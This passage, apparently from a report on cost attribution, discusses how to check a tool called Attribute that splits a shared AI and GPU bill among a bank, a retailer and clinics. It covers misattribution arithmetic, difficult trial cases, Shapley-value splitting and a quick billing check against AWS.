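Suppose the true costs are $5,500 for the bank, $14,000 for the retailer and $4,500 for the clinics, and Attribute reports $7,000, $12,000 and $5,000. Both sets of figures add up to the $24,000 bill, but the differences between them add up to $4,000. Half of that, $2,000 or about 8% of the bill, is assigned to the wrong accounts.

As well as clerks clicking "draft reply", the trial should include the difficult cases: the overnight refund agent, retries, replies that the gateway has stored, and several agents in one process. It should also report how much of the bill Attribute leaves unassigned. A tool that assigns 90% of a bill correctly and leaves the rest unassigned may be more useful than one that assigns everything and gets 8% wrong.

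The cost of a shared GPU has no single true split, so Fernhill would have to choose a rule for dividing it before the trial. If it chose busy time, it could replay each customer's requests separately and measure how long the GPUs worked. If it chose the Shapley value, it would also have to replay every combination of customers, which is manageable with three customers. Fernhill could then check Attribute's split against the rule, although Fernhill and the retailer might still disagree about whether the rule was fair.

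Instead of a month-long trial, a company can do a smaller check in an afternoon. Fernhill could create a fictional customer, send 1,000 requests in its name under a separate Bedrock role, and note the number of tokens. Two days later, when AWS has updated its billing data, Fernhill could compare the cost on the AWS bill with the cost in Attribute.
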